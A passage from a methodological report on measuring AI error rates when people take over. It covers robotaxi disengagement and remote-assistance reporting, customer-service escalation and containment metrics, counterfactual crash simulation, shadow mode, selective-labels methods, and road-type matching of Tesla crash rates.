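A broken sensor clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a bad decision qualifies when everything is working, such as when the software misjudges a lorry merging into its lane. After the driver takes over and the danger passes, the system could drive on as before, so a company might reasonably say that nothing had malfunctioned. Another company might report the same event because the definition also mentions "degraded" performance. The old problem of differing definitions could therefore return in the new data, affecting the errors that matter most for judging how the car would drive alone.

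California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* requires less explanation than before. It has spaces for the date, time and coordinates, and for one or more of nine numbered causes, such as "software issue" or "weather conditions". Its notes call for a plain-language description, but the form has space only for the cause numbers. Researchers can use the exact coordinates to look up the road, which is more useful than the old list of road types. The form has no space for what the car was about to do when the person took over.

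#### Immobilisations

A driverless car is immobilised when it stops in a live traffic lane, can't continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person at the scene or a remote driver. Under this wording, a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then moves off on a remote worker's advice has not been immobilised.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic signals went dark and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's paper. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. But the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot, according to the same paper. The new definition would exclude any stop that ended without a person driving the car, however long it lasted.

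Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such stops only from news reports and social media. San Francisco's transport officials warned in 2023 that they probably knew of only a fraction of the incidents, since most happened late at night when few people were around to notice. The new reports should give a far better count of the worst cases. They must include how long the car was stuck, what the company tried before someone drove it away, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

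#### Hard braking

In California, companies must report hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), at a rate of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The state's DMV chose these thresholds to avoid collecting large numbers of harmless stops, which could mislead the public. It also dropped a plan to require a full description of what led to each event, because companies would have had to compile the descriptions by hand.

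Unexpected braking is worth tracking because 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But the measure leaves out slower streets, where cars are more likely to meet pedestrians, and it doesn't apply to deployed services. It also counts needless stops together with stops that saved a life. If a car fails to brake when it should, there is nothing to report unless it crashes.

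All of these measures could easily miss a recent case. The DMV imposed its freeway ban on Waymo after the company's cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). A car that enters a closed lane at a steady speed has not braked hard or become immobilised, and no one takes over if the car is empty. The new rules do let police officers send companies a notice, but only when an officer sees a car break a traffic law.

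### Remote assistance

When a driverless car asks a remote worker for help, the request does not count as a disengagement, because the system stays in charge. California's new rules do not require companies to count these requests either. The public therefore depends on what companies volunteer, and all seven companies that Senator Markey asked in February 2026 declined to say how often their cars get such help.

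The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles hand off to humans. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, said that the frequency "varies" and that it was confident in its procedures (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility said that its rate kept changing as the technology improved, that companies measured it differently, and that the numbers "could be misleading". Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial confidentiality. Tesla skipped the question but answered the ones before and after it.

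Motional, which is developing robotaxis, came closest to giving data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but now account for about 6%. The drop suggests that its cars have become much better at getting around such obstacles. It doesn't show whether they ask for help more or less often overall than in 2022, because the total number of interactions is unknown.

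Waymo gave the most detailed argument for withholding the figure. In its letter to Markey, the company says the number of requests isn't "material to understanding the performance" of its system. It says cars sometimes request help when they could continue safely without it, and in the vast majority of cases they resolve the question themselves before a worker answers. Some requests have nothing to do with driving, such as those to check whether the inside of the car is clean. Waymo also says requests per mile have fallen over time, and that exact figures would show competitors how its engineering is progressing.

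The first part of this argument is sound. A car that requests help early and often may be safer than one that rarely does, so a raw count of requests would be a poor way to rank companies. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would exclude cleanliness checks and questions the car resolved itself. Waymo logs every interaction between workers and cars, so it could presumably calculate the proportion. It may have a good commercial reason to keep the figure confidential, but the figure would still be informative.

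Waymo disclosed that it has 70 workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that a worker is on duty. The workers are too few to watch every car continuously, and Waymo says they don't monitor a car until it requests help.

The staffing figure is much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help, because very different rates fit the published numbers. If an average request takes 30 seconds and workers are busy half the time, each worker handles 60 requests an hour, which works out to one request for every 6 miles the fleet drives. If a request takes two minutes and workers are busy a tenth of the time, each handles three an hour, or one per 113 fleet miles. The 70 workers also include a team that deals with crashes and emergency services, so not all of them can take routine requests.

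Remote workers can do different things at different companies, so handoff rates would be hard to compare even if every company published them. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox say that their workers can only offer information or advice. Tesla's workers can also drive the car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but said in February 2026 that it had never used it outside training. A Tesla worker steering the car is a much larger handoff than a Motional worker approving a lane change that the car has proposed.

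Markey also asked about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo treated the details as confidential. The public learned from federal investigators about the remote worker's mistaken answer concerning the Austin school bus.

### Crashes just after a handoff

When a car crashes moments after a person takes over from its automated system, attributing the crash to whoever was in control at impact would be wrong in many cases. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, described 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit stopped emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, by which time a person could do very little.

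A crash in California in October 2021 was similar. A test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds after its automated system shut down. The system shut down because its software wrongly treated a tiny rounding error as evidence that the car was in the wrong place.

Regulators and companies deal with this by setting a time window. NHTSA's Standing General Order, the federal rule on reporting such crashes, applies if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In its own safety reports, Tesla counts a crash against its system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

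Both windows would include the Pony.ai crash and the typical Autopilot crash that NHTSA described. They differ when the driver takes over between 5 and 30 seconds before impact. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds and 870 metres in 30. If the system drifts towards a closed lane and the driver takes over, brakes on a wet road and skids into a barrier eight seconds later, the crash belongs in the federal data but not in Tesla's count.

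A longer window has the opposite problem, because it can include crashes the system had nothing to do with. A driver might switch the system off to leave the freeway and then hit another car at the end of the exit ramp 25 seconds later. The company must still report that crash if it is serious enough. This does little harm in the federal data, because the order is meant to bring crashes to the regulator's attention and a report doesn't assign blame. But a researcher who counted every report as the system's fault would inflate its crash rate.

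Neither window is correct for every purpose. A company could avoid choosing between them by publishing, for each crash, the number of seconds since the handoff. Readers could then apply any window and see whether the crash rate changed much. A cluster of crashes in the first two or three seconds after a handoff would suggest that the system was handing over control when nobody could prevent the crash.

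Researchers can also lose these crashes when they clean the data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, describes a comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. The researchers started with crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, then removed incidents in which the automation wasn't engaged, along with some that weren't on public roads or weren't real crashes. Excluding crashes of cars that people were driving by hand makes sense, but checking only whether the system was on at impact would also exclude any crash that followed a last-second handoff. The effect should be small for a fleet with nobody on board to take over, and larger for test cars with a driver.

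### Customer-service and office agents

Companies that use AI agents to answer customers commonly publish three figures. The *escalation rate* is the share of conversations that the agent passes to a person. The *containment rate* is the share that end without reaching a person. The *resolution rate* is the share in which the customer's problem is solved, though companies differ in how they decide what counts as solved.

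Containment is easy to measure because the software records whether it transferred the chat. Containment is close to what this report calls coverage, and it doesn't measure how well the agent did. A customer who gets a refund and one who gives up in frustration both count as contained.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company, and its AI agent transfers 300 of them to staff. Of the other 700 customers, 500 get what they need, 120 give up, and 80 leave believing a wrong answer. The company then makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 100 of the 300 customers who would have used it give up instead. Suppose also that staff solve every problem that reaches them. The table counts both giving up and a wrong answer as errors by the agent.

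| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | 30% | 20% |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Share of all customers whose problem the agent solves | 50% | 50% |
| Kept-case error rate | 28.6% | 37.5% |
| Share of all customers who get help from the agent or a person | 80% | 70% |

The first two figures make the agent look better after the change, but it is no more capable than before, and a tenth of all customers no longer get the help they would have received.

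Whether a resolution rate avoids this problem depends on how the company recognises a solved case. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin and charges for each resolution, has counted both confirmed and assumed resolutions. A resolution is confirmed when the customer says the answer was satisfactory, and assumed when the customer leaves after the agent's last answer without asking for more help. Many people do leave once they have what they need, so the assumption is often right. But in the example, all 120 customers who gave up and the 80 who believed a wrong answer would also be counted as resolved. The company could then report a resolution rate of 70% when the true figure was 50%.

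The resolution rate also depends on the denominator. In the example, the agent really solves the problems of 500 customers, who make up 50% of all customers, or 71% of those whose chats stayed with the agent. Either figure could be reported as the "resolution rate".

Checking whether customers come back with the same problem may miss some false resolutions. The Taobao agent's customers came back no more often than those served by people, yet gave lower ratings. Some may have got what they needed but disliked the experience, while others may have given up or looked for help elsewhere. Asking customers afterwards whether their problem was solved would distinguish these groups better, at least among those who answered.

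A low escalation rate isn't always good, because some requests should go to a human, such as a refund above the agent's spending limit. The rate can also stay the same while both the agent and its work change. A better agent that gets harder requests may escalate as often as its predecessor, and so may a worse agent if the company filters out the requests it can't handle. To tell these cases apart, a company has to track the same kinds of request over time.

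#### Interrupting an agent at work

People can step in while an agent is still working on a longer task. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

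Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, probably because they supervise it differently rather than because it makes more errors for them. A user who approves every action can reject a bad one before it happens and has little need to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. Counts of takeovers by test drivers in cars are hard to interpret for a similar reason, since they depend on the driver's habits as well as on the system.

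On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. A company that published only the interruption rate would therefore leave out most of the times the agent needed a person. Even the two figures together wouldn't give an error rate, because people also interrupt when they change their minds about what they want, and they miss some mistakes.

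### From a count of handoffs to an error rate

If a company keeps the same definition of a takeover, the same instructions to staff and the same mix of work, a fall in takeovers is good evidence that its system needs less help. The records can also show how much human work the service depends on and where the system gets into difficulty. All of this is useful to the company, which knows when its routes or definitions have changed, but outsiders usually don't know about those changes.

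Even a perfect count of handoffs wouldn't show how often the AI would have erred without them. If each takeover prevented at most one crash, Waymo's 174 disengagements in the final year could have prevented between 0 and 174 crashes. For Nuro, the range is 0 to 244, over a twentieth of the distance. To narrow those ranges, someone has to work out what the car would have done without each takeover.

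## Reconstructing what the AI would have done without the handoff

By early 2017, Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, was working out what its cars would have done without each takeover. According to a blog post from that year, *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, the project's engineers replayed disengagements in a simulator and counted one as a real incident only if the car would have hit something.

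Waymo published the results of such replays in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The study covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a test driver on board. It also includes 65,000 miles that cars drove with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. Waymo has long since replaced that software, but the study shows how much a record of real crashes can leave out.

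### How Waymo simulated the missing seconds

The analysis of each disengagement had up to four steps:

1. Engineers gave a simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its recorded sensor data. The self-driving software then carried on from there.
2. They compared the simulated car's path with the paths that other road users really took. If the paths never overlapped at the same moment, they recorded no contact.
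3. If the paths did overlap, a model of human behaviour replaced the other road user's recorded path. It predicted when that person would have reacted, and how they would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touched, the engineers estimated the risk of injury from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

The third step prevents some false alarms. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never has to brake. Without the third step, the automated car keeps slowing in the replay and the car behind drives straight through it, although a real driver would have slowed down too.

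Waymo ran each simulation with the software version that was in the car at the time of the takeover. Engineers had used these takeovers to improve the software, so simulating with a newer version would have given a misleading result, probably with fewer collisions.

### What the simulations added

The cars actually touched something 20 times. The simulations added 27 contacts that the test drivers had probably prevented, which raises the total to 47 and the rate from about one contact per 305,000 miles to one per 130,000.

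In two of the 20 real contacts, the test driver had taken over before the impact, and simulating the event without the takeover produced a somewhat worse collision. Schwall and colleagues used the simulated severity for those two and counted them as simulated, so they reported 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 14 | 2 |
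| Vehicles turning or crossing paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Another vehicle reverses into the Waymo car | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| All contacts | 18 | 29 |
| Contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |

Takeovers prevented some kinds of crash much more than others. Among the actual contacts, the most common kind was another driver running into the car from behind. Crashes between turning or crossing vehicles appear only once among the actual contacts but make up nearly half of the simulated ones. A test driver can brake for a lorry that ignores a stop sign, but can do little about a car coming up from behind.

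The takeovers also hid a weakness in how the cars turned right. In four of the simulated crashes, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The test driver took over each time, and in each simulation the software made the turn and the two cars collided. None of the actual contacts happened this way.

Schwall and colleagues counted every disengagement, including routine ones, and found no contact in more than 99.9% of them. If 27 contacts came from fewer than 0.1% of the disengagements, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or an average of at least one every 226 miles.

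### How far to trust the simulations

Because so many takeovers appeared harmless, even a low error rate in the simulations matters. If the simulations were wrong about one in a thousand of these takeovers, they missed about 27 contacts, as many as they found.

The method could easily miss some contacts, because it used the model of human reactions only when two paths overlapped, so the model could remove a contact but never add one. Suppose a car is reversing out of a driveway, and the test driver takes over, stops and sounds the horn. The other driver hears it and stops too. In the replay, the automated car drives safely past the stopped car, but without the horn the other driver might have kept reversing and hit the automated car.

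Waymo's models also predicted a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. Suppose there are 1,000 takeovers in which a typical driver would have reacted in time, but one driver in 50 would have been looking at a phone and reacted too late. The simulations would predict no contacts, but the expected number is 20. The simulations can also predict too many contacts, if some drivers would have avoided a crash that the typical driver would not. Schwall and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities and suggested giving each outcome a probability instead.

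At least one result depended on an assumption about the other driver. In the head-on case, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, which is plausible but can't be checked.

The simulations covered only a few seconds after each takeover, and only the first impact. Leaving out later impacts probably makes little difference, because the first is usually the worst. The short time window could matter more when danger develops slowly, for example when the car stops somewhere awkward and causes a crash a minute later.

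Waymo also built the driving software, the simulator and the models of human reactions, and it kept those models private. The study more than doubled the number of contacts on the company's record, so it wasn't simply flattering, but outsiders couldn't rerun the cases with different assumptions about how people react. Published alternatives now exist, such as the one in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), whose simulation data are openly available. A regulator could ask companies to run their takeovers through a shared model as well as their own. The 2017 blog post favoured making every company report the takeovers that would have ended in a crash, but noted that this takes a good simulator, which the law could hardly require every company to have.

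Reporting near misses would also help, since Waymo's totals count a car that narrowly misses a cyclist the same as one that never comes close. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) sorts simulated encounters by how close in time the vehicles came to colliding, and classes anything within half a second as a near-crash. The same scale could show how many of Waymo's harmless takeovers would have been near-crashes. However, the other vehicle in those simulations follows a fixed path and never reacts, so they don't include Waymo's third step.

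#### Can anyone check the answer?

Real driving never shows what would have happened without a takeover, so researchers test these methods in simulation, where they can run the same scene twice. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested world models, neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see after a given action. They built 186 cases in a conventional driving simulator. In a typical case, a car pulls out of a side street. The world model is given only the footage from before that car appears, and has to generate the next second of video as if the vehicle carrying the camera had sped up or braked. Rerunning the scene in the simulator with that change gives the correct video.

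Both models the researchers tested tended to leave the other car out or put it in the wrong place. On a scale where 0 matches a scene without the event and 1 matches the correct video, the models averaged 0.38 and 0.31. Their scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 when the researchers also supplied footage of what happened next. A world model that works only from earlier footage could therefore make a necessary takeover look unnecessary by generating a road without the danger.

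Waymo's 2020 method avoided this error because it started from the recorded paths of other road users. But Waymo has since demonstrated a world model that replays recorded drives along different routes, according to Zhang and colleagues. They didn't test that model, so its accuracy at this task is an open question.

Their test also left out people's reactions. The other vehicles followed fixed scripts, which the researchers defended by arguing that drivers need about a second to react. Waymo's simulations ran longer, so they depended on predicting reactions, and those predictions are still hard to validate. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that a simulator can match recorded drives and still behave implausibly once a vehicle does something different. It also found no standard way to show that such simulators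 are good enough for safety work.

Miles driven without test drivers provide a rough check. Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about 0.5 contacts at the rate that includes simulated contacts, and about 0.2 at the rate for actual contacts alone. There was one contact, which is consistent with either rate. A useful check would need far more driverless miles with the same software on the same roads.

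### Running the AI silently beside a person

In some kinds of work, the AI can process every case while a person makes all the decisions without seeing its answers. Engineers call this shadow mode. It records what the AI would have decided, so this doesn't have to be modeled as it would in a simulation. The log should also include which cases the AI would have handed off, so that its error rate can be calculated both for the cases it would have kept and for all cases.

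Shadow mode works best when the right answer doesn't depend on who makes the decision. A breast lump is benign or malignant whoever reads the scan, so a later biopsy can show whether the AI was right.

This method works less well when the person's decision hides the outcome. Suppose loan officers consider 1,000 applications and refuse 300, and a silent AI would have approved 60 of those 300. Nobody learns whether any of the 300 applicants would have repaid, so the AI's own error rate is uncertain by 30 percentage points. The difference between the AI's error rate and the officers' is uncertain by only 12 percentage points, because the 240 applications that both would refuse add the same number of errors to each, and each of the other 60 is an error by either the AI or the officer. As D'Amour explains, the width of this range depends on how often the AI would approve someone the officers refused,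 whatever the total number of refusals. The calculation assumes that an applicant's chance of repaying doesn't depend on whether an officer or an AI approved the loan.

Shadow mode is safe almost anywhere, but it can't measure how the AI would have handled a whole drive. If the silent system would have braked and the human driver keeps going, within a second or two the AI's car would be somewhere else, and the recorded traffic would no longer fit its plan. Similarly, in a customer-service chat, the customer replies to what the person wrote, so evaluators can fairly compare only the AI's first message. After that, they have to simulate how people would have reacted.

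### Making the AI answer the cases it hands off

An AI already in use can produce an answer to each case it hands off, without that answer being shown to the person who receives the case. The operator then has the AI's answer to every case and can calculate the full-coverage error rate if someone later finds out the right answers. Treating the person's decision as the right answer would wrongly count an error against the AI each time it was right and the person was wrong.

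Outsiders usually can't see the hidden answers. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) shows when outsiders can still estimate how the AI would perform if it answered every case. In the paper's example, an AI faces 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. It answers all the easy ones correctly. It has a 20% chance of answering each hard case, and is right 80% of the time when it does. On average it answers 60 cases and gets 2 wrong, an error rate of 3.3% on the cases it keeps.

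The AI answers a randomly chosen fifth of the hard cases, so each one it answers represents five. The 2 observed errors therefore represent 10 errors in 100 cases, which makes the full-coverage error rate 10%, three times the kept-case rate.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the chance $q_i$ that the AI answers case $i$. Choe and colleagues combine this with a prediction $m_i$ of the chance that its answer would be wrong. As before, $a_i$ is 1 if the AI keeps the case, and $w_i$ is 1 if its answer is wrong. For error rates, their estimate is

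$$\hat e_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,m_i + \frac{a_i}{q_i}\,(w_i - m_i)\right].$$

The first term is the predicted number of errors on all the cases, and the second corrects that prediction using the cases that the AI answered. Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts a 10% error rate on the hard cases. The first term is then 5 errors. For the 10 hard cases that the AI answered, the evaluator predicted 1 error but the AI made 2, so the correction adds 1 × 5 = 5, and the total is again 10.

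The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the answering chances are right. In a test on simulated data, 95% confidence intervals from this method missed the true difference between two classifiers 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on the predictions alone missed it 91% of the time. But when the researchers used simple linear models for both the predictions and the answering chances, neither was right, and the combined method's intervals missed the true difference every time.

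The method works only if the AI has some chance of answering every case. Many AI systems hand off everything below a fixed confidence threshold, so they never answer those cases. No formula can then recover the AI's error rate on them, because the AI could be arbitrarily bad at them without affecting anything an outsider can observe. Choe and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors require suppliers to have their AI answer every kind of case at least occasionally, at a rate the two sides agree on. The supplier wouldn't have to reveal how its system works.

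Nobody should act on forced answers where an error could hurt someone. A hospital can record a forced diagnosis and ignore it, but a self-driving car has to act on its decision for anyone to see the result, so forcing an answer means telling the test driver not to intervene. An office agent falls between these cases. It could finish an escalated task in a copy of the company's systems, without sending real emails or moving real money, but the copy would need simulated customers.

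When no record or test can supply an outcome, evaluators may have to ask experts to estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions about patients' neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can hide what would otherwise have happened. The study keeps cases with certain outcomes separate from those that rest on clinicians' estimates, which is sensible because it lets readers see how much of an error rate depends on opinion.

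### Using differences between the people who take over

Some people let more cases through than others, so their records include outcomes for cases that stricter colleagues would have stopped. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, introduced a method based on this, called contraction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to data from 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

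The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, so the researchers knew whether the released defendants later missed a court date. An algorithm ranked these defendants by risk. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if enough of the riskiest had also been jailed to match the release rate of a stricter group of judges, and they compared the results with that group's.

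The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number of extra defendants in the algorithm's order would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. The researchers could calculate this without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done, because the algorithm only moved people from release to jail.

This works only if lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In New York, which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, and Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign that lenient judges got different defendants from strict ones at the same courthouse and time. The lenient judges must also have no special skill at spotting risks that the records leave out, because the algorithm starts from the people they chose to release. The researchers tested for such skill and concluded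 that it didn't explain their results.

Later researchers treated the problem more formally. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and gives conditions under which differences between decision-makers identify the missing outcomes. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an algorithm's performance can be estimated only as a range if the human decision-maker sees relevant information that the algorithm doesn't. D'Amour points out that combining records from a strict and a lenient group can narrow such a range further than using the most lenient group alone.

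The same reasoning could apply to people who supervise an AI. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 chats to each of two supervisors. The first takes over 200 chats, and the AI makes 24 errors in the remaining 800. The second takes over 50, and the AI makes 66 errors in the remaining 950.

| | Stricter supervisor | More lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Chats taken over | 200 | 50 |
| AI errors in the chats it kept | 24 | 66 |
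| Kept-case error rate | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| Possible full-coverage error rate | 2.4% to 22.4% | 6.6% to 11.6% |

The AI is the same in both columns, so apart from chance variation, the lenient supervisor's narrower range applies to it under either supervisor. If the lenient supervisor takes over only chats that the stricter one would also have taken, then the AI made about 42 errors in the 150 chats that only the stricter supervisor would have taken over, or 28%.

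The method adds no risk if the company only uses differences between supervisors that already exist. Creating them on purpose could be dangerous, since a more lenient test driver waits longer before grabbing the wheel. The method also can't help when the AI hands off cases by its own fixed rule, because then the supervisor doesn't affect which cases are handed off. Nor does it show how the AI would have handled the 50 chats that even the lenient supervisor took over, which were probably among the hardest.

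## Comparing automated and human driving on matched roads and hours

Researchers can also compare an AI with human drivers by counting the crashes each has had, without simulating any that a handoff prevented. This comparison is difficult because the AI and human drivers differ in exposure, which is the amount and kind of driving in which a crash could happen, measured for example in miles by road type and hour.

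### Reweighting the human crash rate

The usual solution is to work out how often people would crash if they drove the AI's mix of miles. Divide driving into conditions, such as freeways and other roads. If $h_s$ is people's crash rate in condition $s$, and $f_s$ is the share of the AI's miles in that condition, the matched human rate is

$$h_{\text{matched}} = \sum_s f_s\, h_s.$$

Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 3 on other roads. A driver-assistance system has no effect on safety, but 90% of the miles driven with it are on freeways. Its crash rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 per million miles. People without the system drive 30% of their miles on freeways, so their rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4, and the system appears to halve the crash rate.

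Matching can also make the comparison more favorable to the AI. Suppose people in a city have 2 crashes per million miles on quiet streets and 6 on busy ones, and drive 80% of their miles on quiet streets. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles on busy streets has a rate of 3.0, which is slightly higher than that average but well below the 4.8 (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6) that people would have on the fleet's mix of streets.

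| Crashes per million miles | Driver assistance | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| People, on their own mix of roads | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Unmatched result for the AI | 50% lower | 7% higher |
| People, on the AI's mix of roads | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Matched result for the AI | no difference | 37.5% lower |

The formula requires the number of human crashes and the miles humans drove in each condition. Police reports give the time and place of a crash, but nobody logs all the driving that ends without one, so researchers estimate mileage from traffic counts. They often have to use broad categories such as "other roads", which includes both country lanes and six-lane avenues. Matching on that category doesn't correct for differences between them.

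### Counting the same kind of crash

A comparison of crash rates has to count the same kinds of crashes, as well as match the miles driven. Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed about once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Tesla's figure for an average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often.

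Robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes damage or injury, but Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, according to *Article 39*, evidence it compiled for European regulators. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. If the same share of the Austin crashes were that slight, excluding them would still leave the robotaxis at more than twice the human rate. Tesla's higher threshold would probably exclude more crashes, so the fair ratio is unknown.

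Another common mistake is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi with the same record as either driver would look twice as dangerous as people. Crashes in American police data involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so this mistake nearly doubles the AI's apparent risk relative to human drivers.

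*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations for avoiding such errors. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and the group included researchers from Waymo, its competitor Cruise, insurers and universities. The first recommendation is to match the human and AI data on both crashes and exposure. Researchers can do this by discarding human miles of a kind the AI doesn't drive, by reweighting the data, or by reporting each condition separately. Where some bias is likely to remain, they should test other assumptions or choose the one that makes the AI look less safe.

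Other recommendations are to publish the sources, each side's mix of driving, the uncertainty in the results, and a description of where and how the AI was operating. Researchers should be cautious about inferring the risk of serious crashes from minor ones. They should also report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because the same gain in miles per crash can prevent different shares of crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash prevents half of crashes, while going from 750,000 to 1 million prevents a quarter.

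The checklist is for cars that need no human driver. Scanlon and colleagues note that having a person who can take over creates further problems, partly because the car keeps switching between automated and manual driving. Tesla's driver-assistance systems work this way.

### Tesla's Autopilot

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Up to early 2021, the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot on than when people drove Teslas themselves with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

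In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) adjusted these figures for road type. A study of mostly Tesla drivers, many around Boston, found that 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways. A larger study of American drivers found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

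Tesla hadn't published crashes by road type, so Goodall assumed that the 2.01 ratio also held for its cars and converted both of Tesla's rates to the mix of roads in the larger study, which was 28% freeway. For the first quarter of 2021, this adjustment raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles but barely changed the manual rate, which went from 48.8 to 49.5. Over all eleven quarters, it reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two of those quarters Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher than the manual rate.

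Even the remaining 10% is uncertain, because it would disappear if the ratio were about 2.3 instead of 2.01. Tesla's 2025 data give a ratio of about 3.5 for manual driving, but they cover newer cars and define freeways differently, so that figure can't simply replace Goodall's.

Goodall also adjusted for driver age, which raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. Drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average, and they make up 12% of American drivers but only 0.7% of Tesla owners. The adjustment mainly affects comparisons with the national average, because Goodall applied the same correction to Autopilot and manual driving.

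In January 2023 Tesla revised its past reports, replacing separate crash rates for manual driving with and without active safety features with a single rate. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, expected the new rate to be close to the old rate for driving with those features, because automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. But the new rate was higher than both old rates in 8 of 11 quarters, which can't happen if it is an average of the two.

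For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's revision increased Autopilot's apparent advantage over manual driving from 51% to 79%. Tesla said it had removed duplicate crashes, invalid mileage records and events in which no airbag or similar device had gone off. Goodall considered several other explanations, including missing data, but couldn't determine the cause from what Tesla had published.

### Tesla's data on Full Self-Driving

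Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets but still requires an attentive driver. Tesla's evidence for European regulators includes miles and collisions by road type in North America from January to October 2025. In the table, a major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar device. The manual figures are for Teslas with active safety features.

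| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles | FSD compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
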